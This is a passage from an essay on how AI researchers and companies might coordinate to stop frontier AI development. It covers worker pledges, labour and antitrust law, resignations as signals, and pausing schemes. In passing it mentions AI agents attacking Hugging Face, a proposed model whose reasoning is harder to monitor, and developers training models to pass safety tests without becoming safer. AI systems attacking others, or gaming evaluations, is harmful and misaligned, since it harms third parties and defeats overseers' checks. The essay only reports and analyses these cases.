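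The website has to let people withdraw, at least when they change jobs, but a few withdrawals could frighten others into withdrawing too. The site could ban withdrawals once the total reached 90% of N, but nervous signers might then withdraw just before that point. Managers can also watch the totals and would have time to offer bonuses for staying.

Even if N people sign, fewer may walk out. A crowdfunding site can charge its backers when a project reaches its target, but a pledge site relies on people keeping their word. In the Hong Kong experiment, 17% of the students said they planned to march, but only 3% later reported marching. If researchers followed through at the same rate, 500 pledges would produce about 90 walkouts. That is probably too pessimistic, because the students hadn't promised anyone they would march and nobody was going to publish their names. Organisers should still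 set N well above the number of people who need to leave.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

Employees of an AI company have already threatened to leave together, though not to stop work. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Three days later, employees threatened in an open letter to move to Microsoft unless the board members resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. About 500 people signed at first, and the number soon passed 700 of roughly 770 employees. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Within days, Altman returned and most of the board left.

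Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board too, so the letter may not have been decisive. But more than 90% of the staff had signed, the share the forum suggestion required.

Signing was unusually safe because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI and said it would match their pay. If the board gave in, the signers would get Altman back, and if it didn't, they could work for him at Microsoft. Like the signers of a dominant assurance contract, they would do well either way. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion was in doubt.

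The OpenAI employees who signed the letter all worked for one company, and its board could meet their demand in a day by changing who ran it. Staff who want a joint stop need several companies to halt work for months, and they can't easily see whether a rival has complied. They also have no equivalent of Microsoft's offer, since another AI developer would hire them to continue the work they want to stop. OpenAI's employees were threatening to keep building AI elsewhere, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would give up the work.

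### Staff organisations

Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that worried employees who plan to stay should form an organisation, whether or not they call it a union. They could demand that their company hire the independent evaluators it had promised in September, or disclose how much computing power it uses for different kinds of work. The organisation could also make the company's promises more credible, because members might notice a broken promise and object publicly.

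Alexander gives an example of how two such organisations could bring about a small joint stop. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, saying that Anthropic will build one if they don't. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build it. If Anthropic's staff said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to worry about the other getting ahead. Alexander acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still build such a model, but hopes the deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

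The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who want to organise. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), it began as a small side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it two days after Coxon's public resignation. She encouraged those staying to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

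Earlier campaigns by technology workers had mixed results. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google then decided not to renew its contract. The programme continued with other contractors.

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work. An earlier letter by Google and OpenAI staff against military uses of AI had almost a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that both companies nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI in classified work for any lawful purpose. Neither letter committed its signers to stop work if their employer rejected the request.

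Some staff have since gone further. In May, Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. That is about 25 times as many Meta employees as had signed the July letter by its first day. The comparison is rough, but it supports Alexander's suggestion that organisers begin with issues that affect people's own jobs.

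### What American labour law protects

As *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB* describes, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers' rights to organise, strike and bargain collectively. It also protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", even among employees without a union. In 1959, seven non-union workers at a Baltimore machine shop walked out because it was bitterly cold inside, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the Act protected them.

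Alexander is therefore right that a small group can have legal protection without forming a recognised union. But he overstates that protection when he says it covers two or more workers "doing anything vaguely labor-activism-shaped". The workers must be acting to further their interests as employees. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, declined to protect nursing-home workers who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because their concern was for the residents. Researchers who strike to protect the public from AI could lose protection for the same reason.

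Alexander accepts that the Act doesn't protect strikers whose cause is unrelated to their workplace, but notes that many safety issues are also workplace issues. His main example is recursive self-improvement, which would also take researchers' jobs. That gives staff a stronger legal case, but a company could settle the dispute by guaranteeing their jobs and still let AI systems do the dangerous research.

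Staff's legal protection also depends on how they refuse. The Act generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and draw their pay while declining some of their tasks. Signers of the May pledge who came to the office but insisted on doing only safety research would probably have no protection, unless their managers agreed. The same problem arises in Alexander's example if researchers refuse to build one kind of model but continue their other work. A full walkout would be legally safer, provided the dispute was about working conditions.

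Even then, a company can hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike over pay or conditions. It only has to offer strikers their jobs back when suitable vacancies appear. The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to direct, hire or discipline others. Senior researchers who lead teams may therefore have no protection, although they are among the hardest to replace.

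Legal rights may also take a long time to enforce. The Nation (2025) describes an organiser among the contract workers on Google's AI who lost his job during a union campaign. He and others complained to the Labor Board, but had little recourse because the Trump administration had left the agency unable to function. Alexander points out that cases over borderline-legal strikes might outlast the race to advanced AI, so strikers needn't fear the penalties much. But a wrongly fired researcher might wait just as long to get their job back.

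### Can staff at two companies agree to refuse?

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Alexander thinks their employees have more freedom, because negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny. Workers do have a *labour exemption*, which lets them join together over wages and working conditions without breaking antitrust law, but the exemption has limits.

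According to *Antitrust and Organized Labor*, the exemption covers workers who act on their own, in their own interests, and don't combine with other groups to restrict competition outside the labour market. They also have to be employees rather than independent contractors. However, the US competition regulator, the FTC, argued in an enforcement policy statement that the exemption doesn't depend on how a firm classifies its workers and may apply when the dispute is about their pay. Courts don't have to follow the FTC's view.

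An agreement between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to refuse to build a certain model would fit the exemption only partly. If no employer took part, the workers would be acting on their own. But they would be trying to keep a product from being built, and a court might not accept that this was in their interests as workers. Their case would be stronger if the model threatened their jobs. American courts don't seem to have ruled on an agreement like this.

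The agreement would be much riskier if managers were involved. If Altman quietly encouraged OpenAI's staff to arrange a refusal with Anthropic's staff, a court might see the workers as go-betweens for a deal between the companies. Alexander acknowledges this risk and calls his example borderline. In 1945, the Supreme Court ruled that an electrical workers' union in New York had lost its exemption by joining manufacturers and contractors to shut out competitors. In 1965, it ruled that a union can also lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose wage terms on others.

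In 1980, American dockworkers stopped handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the usual limits on court orders against strikes still applied, even though the dockworkers' motive was political. But in another case that year, it found the boycott illegal because it put pressure on companies that had no dispute with the dockworkers' union. The second ruling is less likely to apply to AI researchers who refuse their own employer's work than to, say, data-centre workers who refuse to serve a rival developer.

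The safest approach for staff at two companies is probably for each group to make demands of its own employer, without involving managers in any agreement between the groups. Google DeepMind's British staff would also need a dispute with their own employer, because UK law generally doesn't protect strikes in support of another company's workers.

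## Should a concerned researcher or company stop before the others do?

A researcher can resign and a company can halt its own training runs without anyone else's agreement, whereas a pledge or a strike needs other people to join. But stopping alone has drawbacks beyond lost pay or profit. A safety researcher who has left can't object when the company meets to approve its next model, and a careful company that has stopped may lose the lead that gave it time for extra precautions.

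Stopping alone may change what other people believe about each other. Developers in a stag hunt keep building partly because each doubts that the others would stop. When someone publicly quits over the danger, rivals and colleagues can see that at least one insider was serious, and each knows that the others have seen it too.

### Why giving up pay is informative

Anyone can claim to be worried about AI. Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it requires so much effort or sacrifice that few people would take it just to give a false impression. The economist Michael Spence described the classic case in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a hard degree takes less effort for able students. Finishing one is therefore evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

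How much a signal reveals depends on how much more often sincere people send it than others do. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried. If 90% of them and 40% of the rest would sign a mild letter that the boss supports, the letter gets 270 signatures from worried researchers and 280 from others. Seeing a researcher's name on the letter should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the researcher is seriously worried from 30% to 49%.

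Now suppose that 5% of the worried researchers would resign publicly and give up their shares, but only 0.2% of the rest would. Then 15 worried researchers and one or two others would resign, so the outsider can be about 91% sure that someone who resigns is worried. The outsider learns almost nothing from seeing someone stay, because 285 of the 300 worried researchers stay too.

A public resignation is a weaker signal of worry if researchers have other reasons to resign publicly, such as fame or a job in politics. If 2% of the unworried researchers did so, 14 of them would resign along with the 15 worried ones, and a resignation would be hardly more informative than a signature.

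Even a convincing resignation is evidence only of what one person believes. That person may be wrong about the danger, and the colleagues who stayed may not intend to stop even if their rivals do.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026, as paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining research, which makes models more powerful. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

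Coxon gave up unvested stock options when he left, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. His critics doubted that the resignation was as spontaneous as it looked. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats claims that he had been at Anthropic for less than two months. It also notes that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation whose main donor also funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

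Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his posts. Their help with publicity doesn't make his decision insincere. His short stay at Anthropic suggests that he had less invested in the company than a veteran would, though he still gave up whatever he would have earned there.

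The posts spread much further than earlier warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares them with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and later 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

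Colleagues then backed Coxon under their own names. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Hubinger gave his own estimate of the risk and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

Coxon says he is not a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets and only said publicly what AI researchers discuss in private. His posts therefore played much the same role as the cook's announcement about the messy faces. The replies may have added more than the posts did, because they came from people still working at the companies.

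However, most of those people stayed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asks whether Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who had talked of burning his equity to the ground, would do so once the company's stock-market listing raised billions. He may have meant it, but outsiders can't tell until he gives up the equity.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that no AI law was likely to pass before the new year. Some company leaders repeated that they were willing to slow down, especially if their rivals did too.

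### What Coxon's resignation may not have caused

Coxon's argument was hardly new, so its wider reach probably came from the timing. Lichtenberg points to a public that had already turned against the industry. Polls showed majorities opposing data centres for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which events such as the attack on Hugging Face had since dried out.

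Lichtenberg also suggests an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so 170 million views aren't evidence that Coxon is right. They are also poor evidence of what the next resignation will achieve. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, but the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon's example influenced him.

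### The argument against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA" started a long dispute that autumn about whether people should follow Coxon's example. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he thinks is best but unlikely. Plan C covers what to do without one. Since there may well be no pause, he thinks people should support one while keeping the chances of survival under Plan C as high as possible.

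Those chances depend on the companies that take *alignment* (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) seriously. In Buterin's summary, these companies widen their lead over less careful rivals, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They use the pause to make one system as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. If worried staff quit and careful companies stop today, there may be no lead left to allow such a pause, and fewer people who know how to use one. Alexander also thinks that demanding unilateral stops would make even a global pause less likely.

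Decker (2026) agrees with him in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that safety measures take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and every company would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. He recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse that now look silly.

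But a company that races to widen its lead also brings dangerous systems closer, and so uses up time that everyone might need. Plan C also depends on the companies recognising the right moment to pause and agreeing to do it, under more pressure than they face now. Alexander accepts that they may fail.

### Two replies

Mowshowitz answered on November 2. He starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He accepts that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope therefore lies in Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think it's obvious that each person or group should. If hundreds of safety-minded people already work at the leading companies, one more departure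 may do little harm to Plan C.

He also thinks the two plans compete less than Alexander suggests. He concedes that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. For example, under either plan it may be useful for managers to know that they will lose staff if they act recklessly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on different grounds on November 28. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for America to race ahead. In both, he says, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do.

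Buterin takes his standard from Alexander, who had earlier written that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same, and should prefer methods that work better for people who are right. Logical debate is such a method, at least under good conditions, but violence works equally well for either side. Racing fails this test because any developer can use the same justification. This is why the companies that each trusted their own system and feared their rival's ended up in a prisoner's dilemma.

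Glover's objection to asking "what if everyone did the same?" also applies here. Alexander could say that his rule is to race only when others will race anyway and the careful side has failed to get an agreement. If everyone sincerely followed that rule, nobody would start. But a company can easily persuade itself that these conditions have been met, and Buterin is right that its rivals can too. He claims only medium confidence in his own argument.

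### Armies, nuclear weapons and rival militias

Alexander replied to Buterin with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He sees no reason for the better side to give up if it tries to get an agreement and fails.

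Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a second group builds its own militia to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, and a third country races to build that many to threaten the world before a hostile country does. Pace asks whether the government should reward the supposedly better group for its plan or stop it too.

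Much of the disagreement is about what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't kill the Ukrainians, but in Pace's nuclear example, the better side's weapons can kill everyone, as can the worse side's. Which comparison fits AI depends on how likely a careful company is to lose control of its own system, and neither set of analogies can establish that.

They also put the reader in different roles. Pace mostly asks what a government should do about two dangerous groups, and Alexander would also prefer governments to arrange a pause. But an employee at one of the companies can't stop both groups.

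Some people think taking part is wrong whatever would happen otherwise, so calculations about influence don't matter to them. This is the Solzhenitsyn principle applied to AI. Mowshowitz doesn't believe in absolute moral rules, but he says building something that might kill everyone looks evil by that standard.

### When leaving is worthwhile

For everyone else, the decision depends on a comparison. Let P be the chance of a joint stop if the researcher stays, and Δ how much leaving would raise it. Let V be how much better a joint stop would be than a race the researcher has left, and I how much better the race would go if the researcher stayed.

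Staying is worth P × V + (1 − P) × I, and leaving is worth (P + Δ) × V. Leaving is therefore better when

Δ × V > (1 − P) × I.

The left side is the gain from making a joint stop more likely, and the right side is the loss of inside influence if no joint stop happens.

Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a joint stop would lower that chance to 10% but is itself only 10% likely. The table compares two researchers by how much each one's departure would change the risk of catastrophe in a race, in chances per million. The numbers are illustrative and already assume that others would take over some of each researcher's work.

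| | Safety researcher | Capability researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Danger added by losing their safety work | 8 | 0 |
| Danger added by losing their say in decisions | 2 | 2 |
| Danger removed by slowing capability work | 0 | 5 |
| Inside influence (I) | 10 | −3 |
| Rise in the chance of a joint stop needed | 1 in 11,000 | none |

The capability researcher should leave even if nobody notices, because the job does more harm than the researcher's influence inside the company does good. The safety researcher's decision depends on the chance that resigning will draw attention. If a reaction as large as the one to Coxon raised the chance of a joint stop by one percentage point, the safety researcher would need about a 1 in 110 chance of causing such a reaction to justify leaving. A famous team leader might have that chance, but a junior employee whose resignation no newspaper would report probably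 wouldn't, and should stay if these numbers are right.

These results depend on the beliefs that Alexander and his critics disagree about. If alignment is so hard that safety work inside a racing company achieves nothing, the safety researcher's influence falls from 10 to 2, and a rise of 1 in 56,000 is enough. If the danger is smaller, and a joint stop would lower it only from 2% to 1%, the rise has to be about 1 in 1,100.

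Alexander's pessimism about a joint stop matters much less than whether the safety researcher's leaving would change the chance of one. To be worthwhile, leaving must raise that chance by about 1 in 10,000 if the chance is now 1%, and by about 1 in 20,000 if it is 50%. People who think a joint stop is very unlikely may also think that no resignation could make it much more likely, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

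Leaving could even make a joint stop less likely, because the company would lose someone who might have argued for it from inside. In that case, the safety researcher should certainly stay. Decker adds that companies will ignore warnings from a movement that treats everyone at an AI laboratory as indecent, because they will assume that nothing could satisfy it. In signalling terms, a warning is uninformative if the person would have given it whatever the evidence.

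### How much influence do insiders have?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He wrote at the time that the technology companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan to prevent this, and he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He took the job anyway because he thought he could do some good there.

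Few people have that much say in how a leading model behaves, so the value of I may be unusually high for such a job. Turning down an offer also attracts much less attention than resigning, and would probably have done little to bring about a joint stop. But when someone well known for warning about the risks joins a company, outsiders may conclude that the company is safer than that person thinks it is.

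Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, gives an example of what pressure on a company can achieve. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the parts that overrode state laws, but at the time of Wiblin's account it hadn't offered to let states halt training. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting.

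Wiblin thinks companies respond to such pressure partly because they fear losing staff and struggling to recruit. If so, employees' influence depends on managers believing that some of them might resign. One departure may therefore give those who stay more influence, which offsets some of the loss in the table. The effect would fade if everyone willing to object left.

### Closing a whole company

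A company could make a far larger gesture than any employee. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that politicians could hardly ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that its product is horribly dangerous and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The essay adds that other companies might follow.

A company would have much more to lose than a researcher, though. Suppose the danger in a race is 20% with a careful company in the lead and 24% without that company, while a joint stop would still lower it to 10%. Under the same condition, closing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a joint stop from 10% to about 36%. If the careful company mainly makes the race faster, so that the danger would fall without it, closing is worthwhile even if nobody follows.

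The company may also be unable to close. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. This is easy to believe, since most of OpenAI's staff were ready to move to Microsoft within days of his dismissal in November 2023. If a company did close, its researchers could likewise take their knowledge to its rivals, and closing as a signal would then slow the race very little.

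The temporary pause that Irving proposes carries much less risk. The company would move its capability researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, so it could resume training if nobody followed. If this raised the danger in a renewed race from 20% to 20.4%, the chance of a joint stop would have to rise by only 3.5 percentage points to offset it. But the pause is also a weaker signal, because a company that can resume whenever it likes is risking less.

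Deciding when to resume would also be difficult. Alexander treats a conditional pause as easier to get a company to accept than an unconditional one, but Irving disagrees. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding to its pause, and companies don't usually base decisions on such evidence.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run shows that outsiders may learn little from a short pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. The share price rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that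 they saw it as a serious sacrifice.

In October, Amodei described a larger sacrifice. He said that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. He said this only after the delay had ended, when it was too late for rivals to hold back their own models at the same time.

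## How could the companies stop together and know that the others had?

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, but Amodei did not say what the company had lost by doing so until the delay was over. In a joint stop, the companies would have to agree in advance which work to halt and when, and each would need some way to check that the others had halted it. Several company heads said in 2026 that they wanted to coordinate, but they made few promises that a rival could rely on.

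### What company heads have promised

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Cheap talk may be sincere, but a company that intended to keep building could say the same thing. An example is Hassabis's reply of "I think so" when an interviewer asked him in January whether he would advocate a pause that everyone joined.

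In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide but gave few details. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse to take part.

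In September Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone by admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, would need cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries and some help from their governments. The third would need agreement with authoritarian governments. So Amodei promised to let outsiders check on Anthropic, but he didn't promise to slow down by any particular amount.

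Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

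The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. If each model has to wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26. Researchers can still use the new model for safety work during the wait, and they can use older models to improve the next one.

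Altman and Brockman published the OpenAI statement *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose a starting point for shared safety standards. In September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow down and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He later took them through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

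| Statement in 2026 | Condition | What the company does in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis would advocate a pause (January) | Every other company and country pauses | Keeps building |
| Anthropic wants a way to slow or pause worldwide (June) | Leading developers join and can show they have slowed | Keeps building |
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (September) | None | Admits them |
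| Anthropic postpones pretraining (November) | None | Continues smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic wants a 60- to 90-day wait (November) | A law that binds every frontier developer | Waits 14 days |
| OpenAI wants shared safety standards (November) | Other developers adopt them | Keeps building |

Only Anthropic's unconditional promises are commitments, and it can change or end them at any time. A rival also can't learn from them what Anthropic would do if the rival stopped.

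It isn't clear that Amodei would want a joint stop. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. If China stopped too, his first reason would no longer apply, but the other two still would. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, and suspects the answer is no. But in January, Amodei had said he would prefer a pause that every company joined.

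Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The promise doesn't depend on what its rivals do, but outsiders have no way to tell when the company has reached that conclusion.

### Taking turns

The companies' pauses in 2026 covered different work in different months. OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June, then put off pretraining its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google seems not to have paused. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post critical of Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October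 and November 18.

Pauses at different times can delay AI as much as a joint stop. Suppose two equally advanced companies each pause for six weeks. Whether they pause together or one straight after the other, they end up level and six weeks behind schedule. But if they take turns, the first company has to trust the second to pause later, when the second has nothing more to gain by doing so. Hume described the same problem between two farmers who needed each other's help with harvests that ripened at different times.

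Nobody took turns in this way in 2026. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

### Why company heads don't simply agree

Some people who want a pause doubt that the company heads are helpless. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI could be a huge danger to humanity, and they are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done. If the four met and decided to pause, they could probably win over the other people they needed, and could hire experts to design the inspections. China's leader would also have to agree, but someone could call him, and he has his own reasons not to want an uncontrollable AI in his country.

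Company heads may have less power to stop than they appear to. Investors and staff support Altman, Amodei and Hassabis partly because their companies keep making progress, and might replace a leader who ended that progress. Musk owns more of his company, but he also needs investors who expect it to grow. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus described a continuous series of overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier, so its new shareholders have reason to expect the releases to continue.

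This explains why none of them stops alone better than it explains why they don't stop together. Alaga and Schuett (2023) argue in *Coordinated pausing* that if all the leading developers paused, investors could only keep funding them or accept lower returns from less capable companies. That may be too optimistic, since investors can also invest outside AI.

Another answer is that each leader trusts only his own company. He may think it has to win even if its system is quite dangerous, because he expects a rival's to be worse.

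Leaders may also dislike sharing the result. Suppose two companies could either split the world's resources equally or race, with each having a 49% chance of controlling everything and a 2% chance that everything is destroyed. A company that values losing at zero, and considers destruction nine times as bad as winning is good, would value the race at 31% of total victory (0.49 − 0.02 × 9). It should choose the split unless it values half the world at less than 31% of the whole, as a leader who can't imagine living with a powerful rival might.

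The most cynical explanation for why the leaders keep building is that they don't believe their own warnings, which make the product sound powerful to investors. Others think the leaders do believe the warnings but have pursued progress for so long that they can't see it might be against their interests. Neither explanation is easy to test, because a sincere leader who feared losing the race and an insincere one would both keep building. A detailed written offer to stop, with inspections, would be better evidence of sincerity than another interview.

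Trust among the four is also low for personal reasons. Musk helped Altman found OpenAI and later sued him, so Musk may see little point in making another deal with Altman.

### A pause that a test sets off

Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, worked out what a deal might contain. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
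2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In steps 2 and 3, the developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research papers. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether to halt the research itself. If research continues on small models, the companies could make a sudden leap once the pause ends.

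Under the scheme, every developer knows in advance what triggers the pause and which work it covers, so nobody has to guess when to begin. If the arrangement requires that every developer get the same notice, each also knows that the others have been told. But Alaga and Schuett leave open the most difficult definitions, which are how dangerous a model has to be to fail and how alike two models have to be to count as similar. A company under pressure to resume would argue about both.

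The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | The developers | The developers together |
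| Mutual auditor | Agreements with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the easiest to arrange and the least useful. A contract is stronger, but a developer could break it and pay the penalty, so the penalty has to be large compared with the developer's revenue. They think a mutual auditor offers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and that a law should eventually replace it.

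Companies could abuse any of these versions. A leader could exaggerate a danger to hold its rivals back, and a company that was behind could do the same to catch up. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Secret test questions and whistleblowers help against this.

In 2026 the companies had something close to the voluntary version. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. That is roughly what step 3 requires, but no contract or law obliged any company to pause, and each chose its own response.

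The laws under discussion in Washington would do only part of what a legally required joint stop would do. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge suspend a model only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Suspending one company's model wouldn't stop its rivals from training similar ones.

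### What competition law allows

A joint stop is an agreement among competitors to produce less for a while, and governments wrote competition law largely to prevent such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans anticompetitive agreements between companies.

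A safety motive may not protect the companies from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers. A company could argue that safer AI is progress, but a pact to halt research does not fit the exemption easily.

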